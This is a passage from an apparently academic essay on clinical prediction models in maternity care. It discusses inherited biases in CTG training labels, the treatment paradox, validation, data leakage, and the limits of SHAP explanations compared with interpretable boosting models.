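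Sullivan limits her claim to whether a model can help people explain and understand something. She says she is not discussing deployment, and even allows that high stakes might sometimes *lessen* the need for transparency in use. Applying her claim to the labour room therefore requires a further argument, and the threshold provides part of it. The expected gain from treating can also be written as (*H* + *B*)(*p* − *p**), so a mistake about *p* does more harm when *H* and *B* are large. If the aspirin model puts a woman at 2.3% when her real risk is 0.5%, treating her loses 0.4 units. If the acidaemia program shows 80% when the real risk is 30%, a caesarean loses 40 units, a hundred times as much. This is compatible with Schmidt and Blatt's argument that the reliability people should demand depends on the moral stakes.

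Doing nothing while the evidence is incomplete can also cause harm. If the predicted 80% risk is correct, withholding the caesarean loses 60 units, whereas operating when the real risk is 30% loses 40. Suppose the obstetrician thinks the two risks are equally likely. The average is 55%, just above the threshold, and operating has an expected gain of 10 units. A quick check that could tell the two possibilities apart would raise the expected gain to 30, because she would then operate only if the risk was really 80%. The check is therefore worth up to 20 units, minus any harm to the baby from the delay. It could be an explanation showing that the program had responded to a stretch of lost signal, or a colleague moving the sensor and listening to the heartbeat directly.

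## Conceptual analysis: what models inherit from the clinicians who made the data

The program that showed the midwife an 80% risk learned from records of earlier labours, in which midwives and doctors watched the trace, graded it and intervened when it worried them. Their actions shaped the records and therefore the program. Begley and colleagues, a philosopher and two maternity researchers, argue that this influence can cancel any duty a clinician has to follow an accurate program. They regard it as a problem prior to opacity, one that would remain even if engineers could explain every output.

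### A duty of care to the woman's knowledge

Their argument builds on *Shared decision-making in maternity care* (Begley, Daly and colleagues, 2019). A clinician usually knows more than the woman, which gives the clinician more power over the decision. The two can share the decision only if the clinician narrows the gap in knowledge. So the clinician has a duty of care for the woman's knowledge as well as for her body and mind. Informed consent is not enough to make a decision shared, because one side may decide and the other merely agree. The paper quotes an obstetrician who was astounded that anyone should ask about joint decisions, since staff explain every operation and ask whether the woman agrees.

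Knowledge here means more than true belief. Suppose an obstetrician recommends the best course of care, but does so for the higher fee rather than on the evidence. The woman believes the advice, and has good reason to, since the obstetrician is experienced. She will get the best care only by luck, and she doesn't *know* that it is best. The fact about the fee is an epistemic defeater, a truth that would show her, if she learned it, that she did not know what she thought she knew.

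The example is plausible. The 2019 paper cites a Brazilian study of 243 private patients who had wanted a vaginal birth but had a caesarean. Only 31 of them had a real medical reason for the scheduled operation. The paper also cites a review of 34 studies, with 7,785 obstetricians and 1,197 midwives, in which clinicians named fear of litigation, private insurance and personal convenience among the influences on caesareans. Clinicians who recognise such influences must tell women about them, but they cannot guarantee that a woman ends up with knowledge, just as they cannot guarantee her health.

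It is less clear how much they must disclose. The same review includes the clinician's age and sex among the influences, and a woman in labour could do little with a full list. The case for disclosure is strongest for influences that were strong enough to have changed the advice.

### Four kinds of defeater

Begley and colleagues distinguish four kinds of defeater. The CTG examples in the table are illustrations.

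| Kind | Definition | Example with CTG |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent | The clinician could discover it, given enough effort and honesty | A doctor recommends continuous CTG mainly because a paper trace would help in court |
| Opaque | The clinician could not discover it, however hard she tried | A network's high risk comes from a quirk of the recording machine, buried among thousands of weights |
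| Underdetermined | Other models fit the same data equally well, and nothing shows which of them, if any, describes the real situation | Two networks both give 80%, but by way of different internal features |
| Inherited | The people who produced the training data were subject to it, and the model reproduces its effects | Fearful doctors graded borderline traces as pathological, and the network now does the same |

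Fear of litigation is a defeater that can change from transparent to opaque. A woman can ask her obstetrician whether it affects the advice, and may get an honest answer. Once a network has been trained on thousands of gradings made in that fear, she has nobody to ask, and a percentage on a screen looks more neutral than advice from a doctor who fears being sued. Begley and colleagues conclude that the duty of care extends to everyone who helps produce training data. On that view, a midwife who grades a trace in routine work has obligations to women who will give birth years later, if a developer uses her grading.

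### Underdetermination

The argument about underdetermination starts from an observation by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. If developers retrain a network on the same data from new random starting weights, its intermediate layers end up with different features, but its predictions fit the data about equally well. Hinton's explanation is that training can produce any set of hidden factors that links the inputs to the outputs, whether or not they are the "correct" ones.

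A small invented model shows how this can happen. Let *x*₁ be 1 if the mother has a fever and *x*₂ be 1 if the baby's baseline heart rate is raised, and let the risk of acidaemia be

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(−4 + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)).

If the two signs always occur together in the training data, only the sum *b*₁ + *b*₂ affects the fit. Weights of 2 and 0 fit exactly as well as 0 and 2, and both give a risk of 12% when the signs are present, so the developers could not have used the training data to choose between them. But for a labour with a raised baseline and no fever, the model that puts all its weight on fever gives a risk of 2%, while the one that puts it all on the baseline gives 12%.

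Begley and colleagues go further, arguing that a network can fit the data without representing a mother or a baby at all. It need only represent some abstract structure that matches the measurements. A clinician therefore can't claim to know that its output is about this woman's case rather than something that only resembles it in the relevant respects.

This argument seems to prove too much. Philosophers of science have long debated whether data ever single out one theory, so the same doubt would apply to physiology textbooks and to two experienced midwives who reach the same verdict by different routes. Begley and colleagues concede that the argument, if pushed far enough, becomes part of the general dispute about scientific realism. If two models gave the same risk for every possible labour, the midwife would lose nothing by not knowing which one she had. The practical danger comes from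 models that give the same results on the old data but different risks for an unusual woman. Developers can check for this by training the network twenty times and comparing the twenty risks for her case. If the risks range from 2% to 12%, the midwife should see that range. An explanation based on the internal features of one network would deserve particular caution, since an equally accurate network might supply a different one.

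### Three ways to train a CTG model

Inherited defeaters depend on what the developers used as the label. Begley and colleagues consider clinicians' gradings, patterns in unlabelled traces, and recorded outcomes.

Developers still train models on clinicians' gradings. In *Automated interpretation of cardiotocography using deep learning in a nationwide multicenter study* (2025), two obstetricians at each hospital independently labelled five-minute segments of trace as normal or abnormal. When they disagreed, a senior colleague with over 15 years' experience decided.

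Pooling several readers' gradings by majority vote reduces random error. If three readers are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 78% of the time, so a model trained on pooled gradings could read traces better than any single reader. Pooling does not correct a mistake that all the readers share. If they all learned to treat some harmless pattern as dangerous, the majority grading will contain that mistake and the model will learn it.

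Begley and colleagues believe that clinicians' gradings are flawed in this way, and cite the trials in which continuous CTG led to more caesareans without a clear gain in most outcomes. They also say that switching the machines off would often be better for the client's health. But those trials tested monitoring together with clinicians' responses to it, so the extra caesareans could have come from overreacting to correctly graded traces.

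*Challenges of Developing Robust AI for Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring* (O'Sullivan, Considine and colleagues, 2021) makes a more direct comparison, using a public Czech database of 552 labours. Three experts classed 115 of the traces as pathological, 275 as suspect and 149 as normal, while only 44 of the babies had a cord pH below 7.05. At least 71 of the babies with pathological traces therefore did not have acidaemia by that definition. Some of them may have been in real trouble but delivered in time, so the counts can't show how many of these traces were false alarms.

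A program can sort traces into clusters by their shape, without any grading. Begley and colleagues reply that somebody must still decide where one cluster ends and another begins, and what each means for the baby, so clinicians' biases return at that stage. *Cardiotocography Signal Abnormality Detection based on Deep Unsupervised Models* (2022) reports that the researchers who first clustered heart-rate signals concluded that the method was unreliable for judging a baby's state.

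Newer systems use unlabelled data differently. In *PRISM-CTG*, Wong, Shankar and colleagues (2026) trained a network on over 250,000 hours of recordings, nearly all from before labour, by hiding stretches of each trace and having the network fill them in. Clinicians' opinions hardly affect that task. The network also had to predict the mother's age, the length of the pregnancy, the time left until birth and a code summarising 17 hand-crafted features, such as the baseline. Time to birth depends partly on staff, because a doctor worried by a trace may induce labour or operate. For each particular application, they then fit a final layer to labelled cases, and any faults in those labels carry over to the network. The reply by Begley and colleagues therefore still holds, although human judgement now enters at fewer points, which a reviewer could list.

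Developers can use the recorded outcome for the baby instead of anyone's reading of the trace. In *Development and Evaluation of ML Models for Cardiotocography Interpretation*, Chiou, Young-Lin and colleagues (2025) used objective measurements from the umbilical cord to reduce the subjectivity of reading traces by eye. Begley and colleagues think this approach would best avoid the defeaters they describe, but only if clinicians were absent or did not intervene. Such labours are rare or non-existent, and using records of them would raise ethical questions.

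Clinicians have already decided which women to monitor, so among women on continuous CTG, an epidural might look protective only because the women without one are being monitored for more worrying reasons, such as reduced movements. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, describe the same effect among heart patients, where obesity appears to protect against death. Patients who developed heart disease without being obese often had another, more dangerous cause.

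Outcome labels also have more practical faults. O'Sullivan and colleagues point out that a low cord pH labels the whole recording, even if the cord prolapsed in the last few minutes and the preceding hours were normal. A model trained on short pieces of that recording will learn to treat some healthy stretches of trace as signs of danger.

### An invented example with 1,000 labours

Models trained on outcomes learn from ordinary births, in which staff intervene whenever they are worried. The following figures are invented to illustrate the effect.

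In a hypothetical group of 1,000 labours with the same worrying trace, 100 would end in acidaemia if no one intervened, a risk of 10%. Clinicians deliver 160 of the babies early, which prevents acidaemia in 80 of the 100 who would have developed it. The other 80 early deliveries were unnecessary. The hospital's records now contain 20 cases of acidaemia in 1,000 labours, and a model fitted to those records estimates the risk for this trace at 2%.

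The 2% is correct for labours in which staff behave as they did in that hospital. van Geloven and colleagues call this a risk "under current care". It becomes dangerous when a midwife reads it as the risk of doing nothing. If staff were reassured by the 2% and stopped intervening, there would be 100 cases instead of 20. On the illustrative values used earlier, calling an obstetrician was worthwhile above a risk of 2%, so the model puts this trace exactly at the threshold when it should be far above it.

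More data would not help, because with 1,000,000 such labours the model would only estimate the 2% more precisely. The model can also rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose a milder trace has an untreated risk of 5% and clinicians hardly ever act on it. The recorded risk is then 5% for the milder trace and 2% for the worse one, so the model ranks the milder trace as riskier.

Researchers in obstetrics know this as the treatment paradox, and Cheong-See, Allotey and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction models in obstetrics*, discuss it. A project website, *The treatment paradox*, summarises their examples. One model of complications in pre-eclampsia did not pick out high blood pressure as a predictor, possibly because women with high blood pressure had received drugs or an early delivery. In another study, described on the same site, fever in labour seemed to protect babies from acidosis until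 the researchers took caesareans into account. (The evidence there is thin. Neither association was statistically clear, and raising the temperature that counted as a fever also reversed the direction.)

The website goes through several simple remedies. Applied to the 1,000 labours, none of them recovers the 10%.

| What the developers do about early deliveries | Calculation | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
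| Ignore them | 20 / 1,000 | 2% |
| Leave those labours out of the data | 20 / 840 | 2.4% |
| Make early delivery an input, and set it to "no" | 20 / 840 | 2.4% |
| Count every early delivery as a bad outcome | 180 / 1,000 | 18% |

Leaving out the early deliveries fails because clinicians chose them for a reason, so the 840 labours that remain are the safer ones. Entering treatment as an input fails for the same reason. Van Geloven and colleagues show this with a heart-risk model from New Zealand. The model gives a 75-year-old smoker on blood-pressure tablets a five-year risk of 15%, and changing the entry to "no tablets" lowers it to 11%. The risk drops because people who take the tablets tend to have a history of high blood pressure, which the model doesn't include, and not because she would be safer without them.

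### Whether validation removes the defeater

A defender of reliability, such as Durán or Jongsma, might answer that a model's origins don't matter once it has passed a test against outcomes. This is a good answer to the worry about biased gradings. If a network trained on over-cautious gradings turned out to predict acidaemia well, the fears of the doctors who graded its traces would give little reason to distrust it. Where the outcomes are sound, then, an inherited defeater is a reason to demand validation, and it loses most of its force when the validation succeeds.

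The answer fails when treatment has altered the outcomes, because the test cases have the same fault as the training cases. In the invented hospital, the model that gives 2% is perfectly calibrated, and tests at a second hospital with similar habits would confirm this. In a third, where staff rescue only 40 of the 100 babies, the records would show 6%. The developers might then recalibrate the model to 6% without anyone noticing that the untreated risk was 10% in all three hospitals.

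The same problem affects comparisons between models and clinicians. O'Sullivan and colleagues describe a network, trained on more than 35,000 births, that flagged 50% of the compromised babies, whereas clinicians had intervened for 31%. The false positive rates were 14% and 15% respectively. Such a comparison counts a successful rescue as a needless intervention because the baby was born well. Scored this way, the clinicians in the invented hospital would have a sensitivity of zero, because all 20 babies with acidaemia were among those they did not deliver early.

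The timing of the recordings adds to the difficulty. *Time-Dependent Association Between Cardiotocographic Features and Hypoxic-Ischemic Encephalopathy* notes that most CTG classifiers use signals from shortly before birth, when intervention is unlikely to be useful. One network in that paper reached a specificity of 96.5% and a sensitivity of 56% on the last 15 minutes of labour. A midwife cannot know that the last 15 minutes have begun, and where staff ended the labour with a caesarean, their decision determined which 15 minutes were the last.

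This matters more to the midwife when the predicted risk is low. If the treatments staff used did more good than harm, the risk without treatment is at least as high as the recorded risk, so her 80% is, if anything, an underestimate. A reassuring 2% deserves more suspicion, because treatment may have kept the recorded risk low. The 80% may also describe babies who did badly despite everything staff did, which is another reason not to read it as a case for operating.

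### Repairing the outcomes

The midwife and the woman would like to know the risk if they wait and the risk if they deliver now. Statisticians call estimating these risks prediction under interventions. It is difficult because each labour reveals only one of the two outcomes. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls the other outcome "logically unobservable" and warns that the usual assumptions for estimating it may have little credibility where people chose treatments deliberately.

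Causal methods can sometimes estimate what would have happened without intervention. Suppose the clinicians in the example of 1,000 labours were reacting to thick meconium, which was present in 180 of them. Without early delivery, 90 of these 180 babies would have had acidaemia, as would 10 of the other 820. Staff delivered 160 of the 180 early, more or less at random, and 10 of the remaining 20 babies had acidaemia. The analyst gives each of those 20 labours a weight of nine (180 divided by 20), so their 10 cases count as 90. Adding the 10 cases from the labours without meconium gives 100 in 1,000, the correct 10%.

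The calculation works only under conditions that a labour ward may not meet. Somebody must have recorded the meconium. If the doctors were responding to something unrecorded, such as a midwife's sense that the woman looked ill, the weighting cannot correct for it. Staff must also have left some women with meconium alone. If they had delivered all 180, the records would contain no evidence of what happens when staff do not intervene. The result also now depends heavily on 20 labours. With 10 cases among those 20, chance alone makes anything from about 6% to 14% plausible for the whole group.

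van Geloven and colleagues want developers to state which treatment decision a model is for, what care its risks assume, and which assumptions justify any "what if" reading. They also ask for data on when treatments started and stopped and on the reasons behind them. This gives the duty that Begley and colleagues place on producers of training data a more definite content than they give it themselves. A midwife can't purge her grading of every bias, but she can write down why she called for a delivery, and that note might be what later allows an analyst to correct the label.

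These methods are hard to apply to labour because staff reconsider the decision every few minutes as the trace changes. Statisticians are still developing techniques for repeated decisions, and *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) presents one. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (2025) examines another approach, which uses a model from a time or place without a new treatment to predict how treated patients would have fared without it. This can give unbiased results if the model predicts well for the relevant patients. For caesareans, though, no modern labour ward could supply records of care in which the operation was unavailable.

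Randomisation would deal with clinicians' unrecorded reasons for treating, because chance would decide who is treated. Van Geloven and colleagues say that trials are the only setting in which purely predictive methods may give valid risks under each treatment, although trials are often small and admit a narrow range of patients. No ethics committee would let researchers assign women with pathological traces to wait. The existing CTG trials don't fill the gap, because women in the intermittent-listening groups had no continuous trace to learn from. Researchers could randomise where clinicians disagree, for instance between delivering now and reassessing in half an hour after a suspicious trace. They could also record a CTG out of sight while midwives listen at intervals. The hidden trace could not then prompt an operation, but what midwives heard still could, and someone would have to decide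 in advance whether to reveal the trace if it turned pathological.

Retraining a repaired model in the ordinary way would undo the repair. If staff trusted the model's 10% risk estimate and delivered every baby with this trace in time, the new records would show no acidaemia among those babies, and a model retrained on those records would give a risk of zero.

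## Retrospective studies: accuracy and built-in explanations

Most of the evidence on how accurate these models are comes from retrospective studies, in which researchers fit a model to the records of past births and test it on other past births. These studies can show how well a model ranks women by risk and how closely its predicted risks match the recorded frequencies, although the treatment women received may distort both results. No midwife or woman sees the predictions, so the studies can't show whether using them would improve care. In many recent studies, researchers also attach an explanation to each prediction, hoping to make up for the model's opacity.

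### Caesarean after induction

A woman whose midwife and obstetrician have offered her an induction may want to know how likely it is to end in a caesarean. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable machine learning model for predicting cesarean section following induction of labor*, built a model to help answer that question from birth records in New South Wales and Queensland. Midwives and other birth attendants filled in the forms behind those records, which makes them producers of training data in Begley and colleagues' sense. The data covered 180,700 women who gave birth between 2016 and 2019 after an attempted induction. All had a single, head-down baby at term, and none had had a caesarean before. Of these women, 20.8% had a caesarean after the attempted induction.

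Hu and colleagues started with 18 items known before an induction begins, such as age, body mass index (BMI), earlier births, smoking, diabetes, and whether the hospital was public or private. They fitted seven kinds of model and chose XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Nobody can follow the combined result by reading the trees. XGBoost was not the best on every measure, but it performed steadily with the fewest inputs (ten) and trained fastest. They then tested it on two further groups.

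| Test group | Women | Had a caesarean | AUC (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales, January to July 2020 | 14,527 | 22.5% | 0.757 (0.747 to 0.765) |
| Victoria, 2016 to 2018 | 14,755 | 19.0% | 0.747 (0.738 to 0.755) |

Among the 2020 births, the model was well calibrated in all five socioeconomic groups. The AUC hardly fell in Victoria, whereas Deuster and Khalil found much larger drops to be typical. But this was an easy test, because the Victorian records included only women without medical conditions or pregnancy complications, and diabetes and high blood pressure are common reasons for offering an induction.

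Machine learning did not clearly improve accuracy either. Hu and colleagues count 23 earlier models for this outcome, all built with conventional statistics, and report AUCs of 0.78 and 0.82 for two of them on new patients. Comparisons between different populations are rough. Most of the older models also needed information that staff don't routinely collect or have only once the induction is under way. The Australian model has the advantage that a midwife could use it before any decision is made.

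Hu and colleagues also estimated how useful the model would be, with a method called decision curve analysis. It builds on the treatment threshold p* introduced earlier. Among *n* women,

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × p* / (1 − p*).

At a threshold of 23%, each false alarm counts as 23/77, or about 0.3, of a true case. The model's net benefit in the 2020 group was 8.9 per 100 women, equivalent to finding 8.9 true cases with no false alarms. Treating every woman would have had a net benefit slightly below zero (22.5 − 77.5 × 23/77 = −0.6). But "treating" here means any action that might help a woman at high risk, and Hu and colleagues do not specify which. Without a named action, nobody can estimate the harm *H* and benefit *B* that determine the threshold, so the 8.9 is not yet the net benefit of any particular decision.

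The model provides only half of the comparison a woman needs when deciding whether to have an induction, because every woman in the data had an attempted induction. If it gives her a 35% risk of a caesarean, she also needs to know her risk if she waits for labour to start by itself. If that risk were 38%, the 35% would be a reason to accept the induction. Whether a woman has a caesarean is also partly a decision by staff, so the model's predictions partly reflect how readily Australian obstetricians operate on particular women. They don't reflect only that, because women with higher predicted risks had more complications however they gave birth.

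Hu and colleagues have put the model online as a free calculator. They recommend studies of its effect on care, ideally randomised trials, before clinicians adopt it.

### Predicting trouble from the first fourteen weeks

Sorting by risk begins much earlier than this, and researchers have compared models with what midwives and doctors already do at that stage. In *Machine Learning–Based First-Trimester Antenatal Risk Prediction for Adverse Maternal and Neonatal Outcomes*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) used the records of 771,101 pregnancies in Sweden, Chile and Singapore. They fitted a separate model for each country, using information available by 14 weeks to predict whether any of a long list of bad outcomes would follow, including birth before 37 weeks, a birth weight under 2,500 grams, stillbirth, and heavy bleeding.

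| | Sweden | Chile | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancies | 727,354 | 5,934 | 37,813 |
| Had a listed outcome | 10.4% | 21.9% | 16.3% |
| AUC of existing risk assessment | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| AUC of the model | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Sensitivity, with about 30% of unaffected women flagged | 50.4% | 55.4% | 44.8% |
| Positive predictive value at that setting | 16.3% | 34.5% | 22.3% |

The models predicted outcomes better than existing practice but were still weak. Among 10,000 Swedish pregnancies, 1,040 would have a listed outcome. The model would flag about 520 of these women and 2,690 others, so it would label about a third of all women high risk and miss half of those with a listed outcome. A flagged woman's risk would be 16.3%, compared with 10.4% for all women. That difference might justify an extra appointment. Li and colleagues want the models to raise awareness rather than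 trigger an immediate referral.

The Chilean comparison concerns midwives most directly. Community midwives there begin the risk assessment at the first contact, using mental, social, medical and obstetric criteria, and a clinician then decides whether to refer the woman to a high-risk clinic. Li and colleagues had no record of what the midwives thought, so they used the referrals as a proxy. But referrals depend on how many places the clinic has, and when a referral leads to care that prevents a complication, it looks like a false alarm (the treatment paradox).

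The comparison is also slightly unfair to the referrals, because a referral is only a yes or a no, whereas the model could rank women by degree of risk. The AUC of a yes-or-no test is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. With a single cut-off at the setting in the table, the Chilean model would score (55.4% + 70.6%) / 2, or 0.63, which is still well above the referrals' 0.52. The referrals separated the two groups of women little better than chance, but how well the midwives themselves judged risk remains unknown.

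Calibration was reasonable in Sweden and Singapore but poor in Chile, where the calibration slope was about 1.45. A slope above 1 means that women's actual risks vary more than the predicted ones. If the predictions were right on average, a Chilean woman with a predicted risk of 40% would have an actual risk of about 50%. Li and colleagues therefore advise using the models to sort women into risk groups rather than to estimate exact probabilities.

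The choice of algorithm made little difference. A large network pretrained on millions of artificial datasets did no better than ensembles of decision trees, and Li and colleagues conclude that the information available from a woman's history at 14 weeks limits accuracy. All the test cases came from the same records as the training cases, so the study had no external validation. A randomised trial is under way.

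### Two models with an AUC of 0.97

Wach, Lewandowski and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning-based prediction of out-of-hospital births in prehospital emergency care*, reached an AUC of 0.97, which looks very high next to the figures above. They used records of 3,002 Polish ambulance calls to women in labour, 267 of whom gave birth before reaching hospital. On these calls, the crew has to decide whether to drive to hospital or prepare for a birth on the spot.

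One input was the stage of labour. In the second stage, the cervix is fully open and birth is close. The published counts show how much the predictions depend on this one input.

| | Birth before hospital | No birth before hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Second stage | 255 | 92 |
| First stage | 12 | 2,643 |

A crew that used only the second stage of labour as its criterion, without the model, would have a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 96.6%, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.96. All the other inputs together add about 0.01 to the AUC. When Wach and colleagues removed the stage of labour, the AUC of their main model fell to about 0.76, roughly the same as that of the Australian induction model. They list this among the study's limitations.

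The crew would most want help with women in the first stage who are going to give birth in the ambulance anyway. The data included only 12 such women among 2,655, far too few to learn much from. The overall AUC can therefore be high even when there is almost no evidence about the cases in which a prediction would be useful.

*Evaluating Postpartum Hemorrhage Transfusion Risk With a Machine Learning Model* (Glance, Nielson and Bonnema, 2026) describes an XGBoost model for predicting which women at an Ohio health system would need a blood transfusion after birth. The model had an AUC of 0.97 when its data included the number of units of blood each woman received, which reveals whether she had a transfusion. Without that column, the AUC was 0.71. Statisticians call this problem data leakage. It is easy to spot when a column is labelled "transfusion units", but much harder when the leak comes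 from, say, a laboratory test that staff order only once a woman is bleeding.

### What reviews of the field found

*Machine learning to predict adverse perinatal outcomes* (Zhang, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies that used routine clinical data to predict preterm birth, stillbirth or a baby small for its age. Developers often included inputs that nobody has at the time of prediction, such as the baby's sex or birth weight, a flaw known as leakage. The reviewers judged the evaluation of every model to be at high risk of bias, and found no improvement in quality since 2022. Only 11 of the 90 studies reported an external validation, and about half of those tested the model only on data from a later period.

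Zhang and colleagues' comparison of methods bears directly on opacity. Where studies reported both, the best machine-learning model beat the best logistic regression by a median AUC of 0.01 for both preterm birth and small babies, and neither difference was statistically significant. For stillbirth the median gain was 0.02, which was significant but came from few studies. An exploratory pooled analysis found a gain of 0.03 for preterm birth (0.01 to 0.06), though results varied greatly between studies. The comparison left out models that read scans or electrical signals, so these results don't apply to CTG.

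Hardly any of this work seems to reach patients. In *Machine Learning Models to Predict Risk of Maternal Morbidity and Mortality*, Vasudevan, Kibria and colleagues (2025) found 39 studies of models that predict complications in the mother from electronic medical records. 34 of the studies came from the United States, China or Israel. None described a tool that clinicians were using in care, and a later search of papers citing them found none either. The closest was a nine-question screen for diabetes in pregnancy, which its developers had tested only on old records. Six of the studies followed a reporting guideline, and few published the code others would need to run the model.

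Some hospitals may use such a model without a published account of it. Vasudevan and colleagues covered only journal articles in English, and their main search dates from February 2023. The lack of published accounts is still remarkable in a field that produces new models so quickly.

### SHAP values

Since XGBoost is opaque, Hu and colleagues added explanations with SHAP, a method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017. About a quarter of the studies in Zhang and colleagues' review used it too. SHAP splits a prediction into a sum:

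f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

Here f(x) is the prediction for one woman, φ₀ is the average prediction for a reference group, and each of the other terms is the SHAP value of one input. The method comes from game theory, where it is used to divide joint winnings fairly among players. The software enters the woman's inputs one at a time and records how much the prediction changes each time. For inputs not yet entered, it averages the prediction over other women's values. The change an input produces depends on the order of entry, so its SHAP value is the average change over all possible orders.

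A hypothetical induction model has two inputs and an average prediction of 20%. The prediction averages 30% for women having their first baby and 24% for women with a BMI of 35. For a woman with both characteristics, it is 40%.

| Order in which the details go in | Points from first birth | Points from BMI |
|---|---|---|
| First birth, then BMI | 30 − 20 = 10 | 40 − 30 = 10 |
| BMI, then first birth | 40 − 24 = 16 | 24 − 20 = 4 |
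| Average (the SHAP value) | 13 | 7 |

The contributions add up to the prediction (20 + 13 + 7 = 40). Ten inputs can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so the software uses shortcuts.

The model gives first-time mothers of unspecified BMI an average risk of 30%, but a midwife who saw the chart's two bars, one of 13 points and one of 7, might reasonably suppose that without the high BMI the woman's risk would be 33%. The figures differ because, in this model, a high BMI adds more to the risk in a first birth than in a later one, and SHAP splits that joint effect between the two bars without showing it separately. So even as an account of the model, the bars do not show what it would predict for a slightly different woman.

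Researchers also average the sizes of SHAP values over many women to rank the inputs, and these rankings are easy to misread. For a logistic regression, each SHAP value is the input's weight times the difference between the woman's value and the average value. It is measured in log-odds, the sum in the exponent of the logistic formula. In the Polish ambulance model, second-stage labour had a weight of 1.39, and 11.6% of the women were in that stage. Being in it therefore adds about 1.39 × (1 − 0.116) = 1.23. Broken waters add only about 0.22, because intact waters had a weight of −0.44 and about half of the women had them. Yet Wach and colleagues report similar average sizes, 0.27 for the stage of labour and 0.22 for the waters, because most women were in the first stage, where this input moves the prediction only slightly.

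This helps to interpret a surprising result from Australia, where a first birth, a higher BMI and an older mother contributed most to the induction model, while pre-eclampsia and pre-existing diabetes contributed least. Hu and colleagues suggest that BMI, age and region of birth already carry much of the same information as these conditions. The rarity of the conditions probably matters too. Only 1% of the women had diabetes before pregnancy, whereas 54% were having their first baby. If diabetes and a first birth each doubled the odds of a caesarean in a simple logistic model, the first birth would still score 25 times as high in the ranking. A midwife therefore can't conclude from the low rank of diabetes that it hardly affects the risk of a woman who has it.

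### Explainable boosting machines

The alternative to a post-hoc method such as SHAP is an interpretable model, and an explainable boosting machine is one of the more flexible kinds. It computes the log-odds of the outcome as

log-odds = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ),

where each *f* is a curve for one input. In logistic regression every such curve is a straight line. Here it can bend, level off or jump. The program fits a very small decision tree to one input, then another to the next, and goes round the inputs many times, each time correcting some of the remaining error. All the trees for one input then add up to a single curve. Developers can also allow a few terms for pairs of inputs.

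Suppose such a model predicts shoulder dystocia, an emergency in which the baby's shoulders stick after the head is born, and starts from log-odds of −3.35, or a risk of 3.4%. If the curve for birth weight adds 1.2 at 4,200 grams and the curve for the mother's height adds 0.4 at 155 centimetres, the total is −1.75, or a risk of 15%. (The two curve values are invented.) The clinician can look up each term on a printed graph, and the height term is the same for every woman of that height, because the model consists of these graphs.

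Bosschieter, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes*, tested the method on four complications. They had records of 158,629 births at 20 hospitals in the north-western United States, and kept some hospitals aside for testing. These are the AUCs at the hospitals that supplied no training data:

| Outcome | Explainable boosting machine | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Deep network |
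|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe illness in the mother | 0.700 | 0.683 | 0.679 | 0.677 |
| Shoulder dystocia | 0.744 | 0.742 | 0.751 | 0.752 |
| Pre-eclampsia before 37 weeks | 0.767 | 0.735 | 0.767 | 0.754 |
| Stillbirth before labour | 0.710 | 0.691 | 0.714 | 0.706 |

Each figure has a margin of 0.01 to 0.02, so the readable model and the opaque ones performed about equally well. Even plain logistic regression did clearly worse only for pre-eclampsia. Three years later, Zhang and colleagues' review found similar results across many more datasets. Rudin's claim that interpretable models can match opaque ones looks right for tables of ordinary clinical data, and the loss of accuracy that London feared is mostly small. Developers have been slow to act on this. Random forests and neural networks, both opaque, were still the most common methods in the studies Zhang and colleagues reviewed.

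Readers can examine the curves in ways that a list of SHAP values for one woman doesn't allow. The curve linking BMI to pre-eclampsia was smooth in some places and jumped in others, and Bosschieter and colleagues presume that the jumps reflect clinical interventions. The jumps therefore show where treatment has probably altered the outcomes. Developers can also edit a curve. Bosschieter and colleagues describe including race as an input during training, so that the other curves don't absorb its effect, and then flattening the curve for race before anyone uses the model.

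Each graph may be readable on its own, but the shoulder dystocia model had 56 inputs, and no one in a labour room will study 56 graphs. Its most important input was the baby's birth weight, which staff can only estimate before the birth, so the model would probably perform worse in practice than in the table.

### Association, cause and treatment

SHAP values and boosting-machine curves describe how a model used its inputs, but they don't identify what causes the outcome or what would change it. In the shoulder dystocia model, the mother's height was the second most important input, and taller women had a lower predicted risk. Bosschieter and colleagues speculate that taller women may have wider pelvic openings, but they add that height is also associated with social background, and the curve would look the same whichever explained the lower risk.

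The inputs considered for the Australian model show how misleading this could be in a consultation. They included the number of antenatal visits and whether the hospital was private. Suppose a woman's chart shows 3 points of her risk coming from her many visits and 3 points from her private hospital. Cancelling appointments would not make a caesarean less likely, because the extra visits are probably a response to some problem. Choosing a public hospital might make one less likely, if private obstetricians operate more readily. The chart shows both as bars of the same length, so she would need knowledge from outside the model to see which change might lower her risk.

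Hu and colleagues nevertheless expect that seeing how each input contributed to a prediction will improve treatment planning for individual women. Their SHAP charts can't support that, because they cannot show that acting on an input would change the outcome. Li and colleagues are more careful, noting that a high SHAP ranking does not measure causal strength and also depends on which data a country records.

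Explanations can also differ when predictions agree. In the earlier example of two models that gave a risk of 12% for a labour with both fever and a raised fetal heart rate, SHAP would attribute the prediction entirely to fever in one model and entirely to the heart rate in the other. Glance and colleagues found something similar in real data when they trained the same kind of model on the hospital's existing records and again after a physician had reviewed and corrected them. The AUC was almost the same (0.71 and 0.705), but the order of the most important inputs changed, because the original records used the label "unspecified" both for vaginal births and for some caesareans.

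### The case against post-hoc explanation

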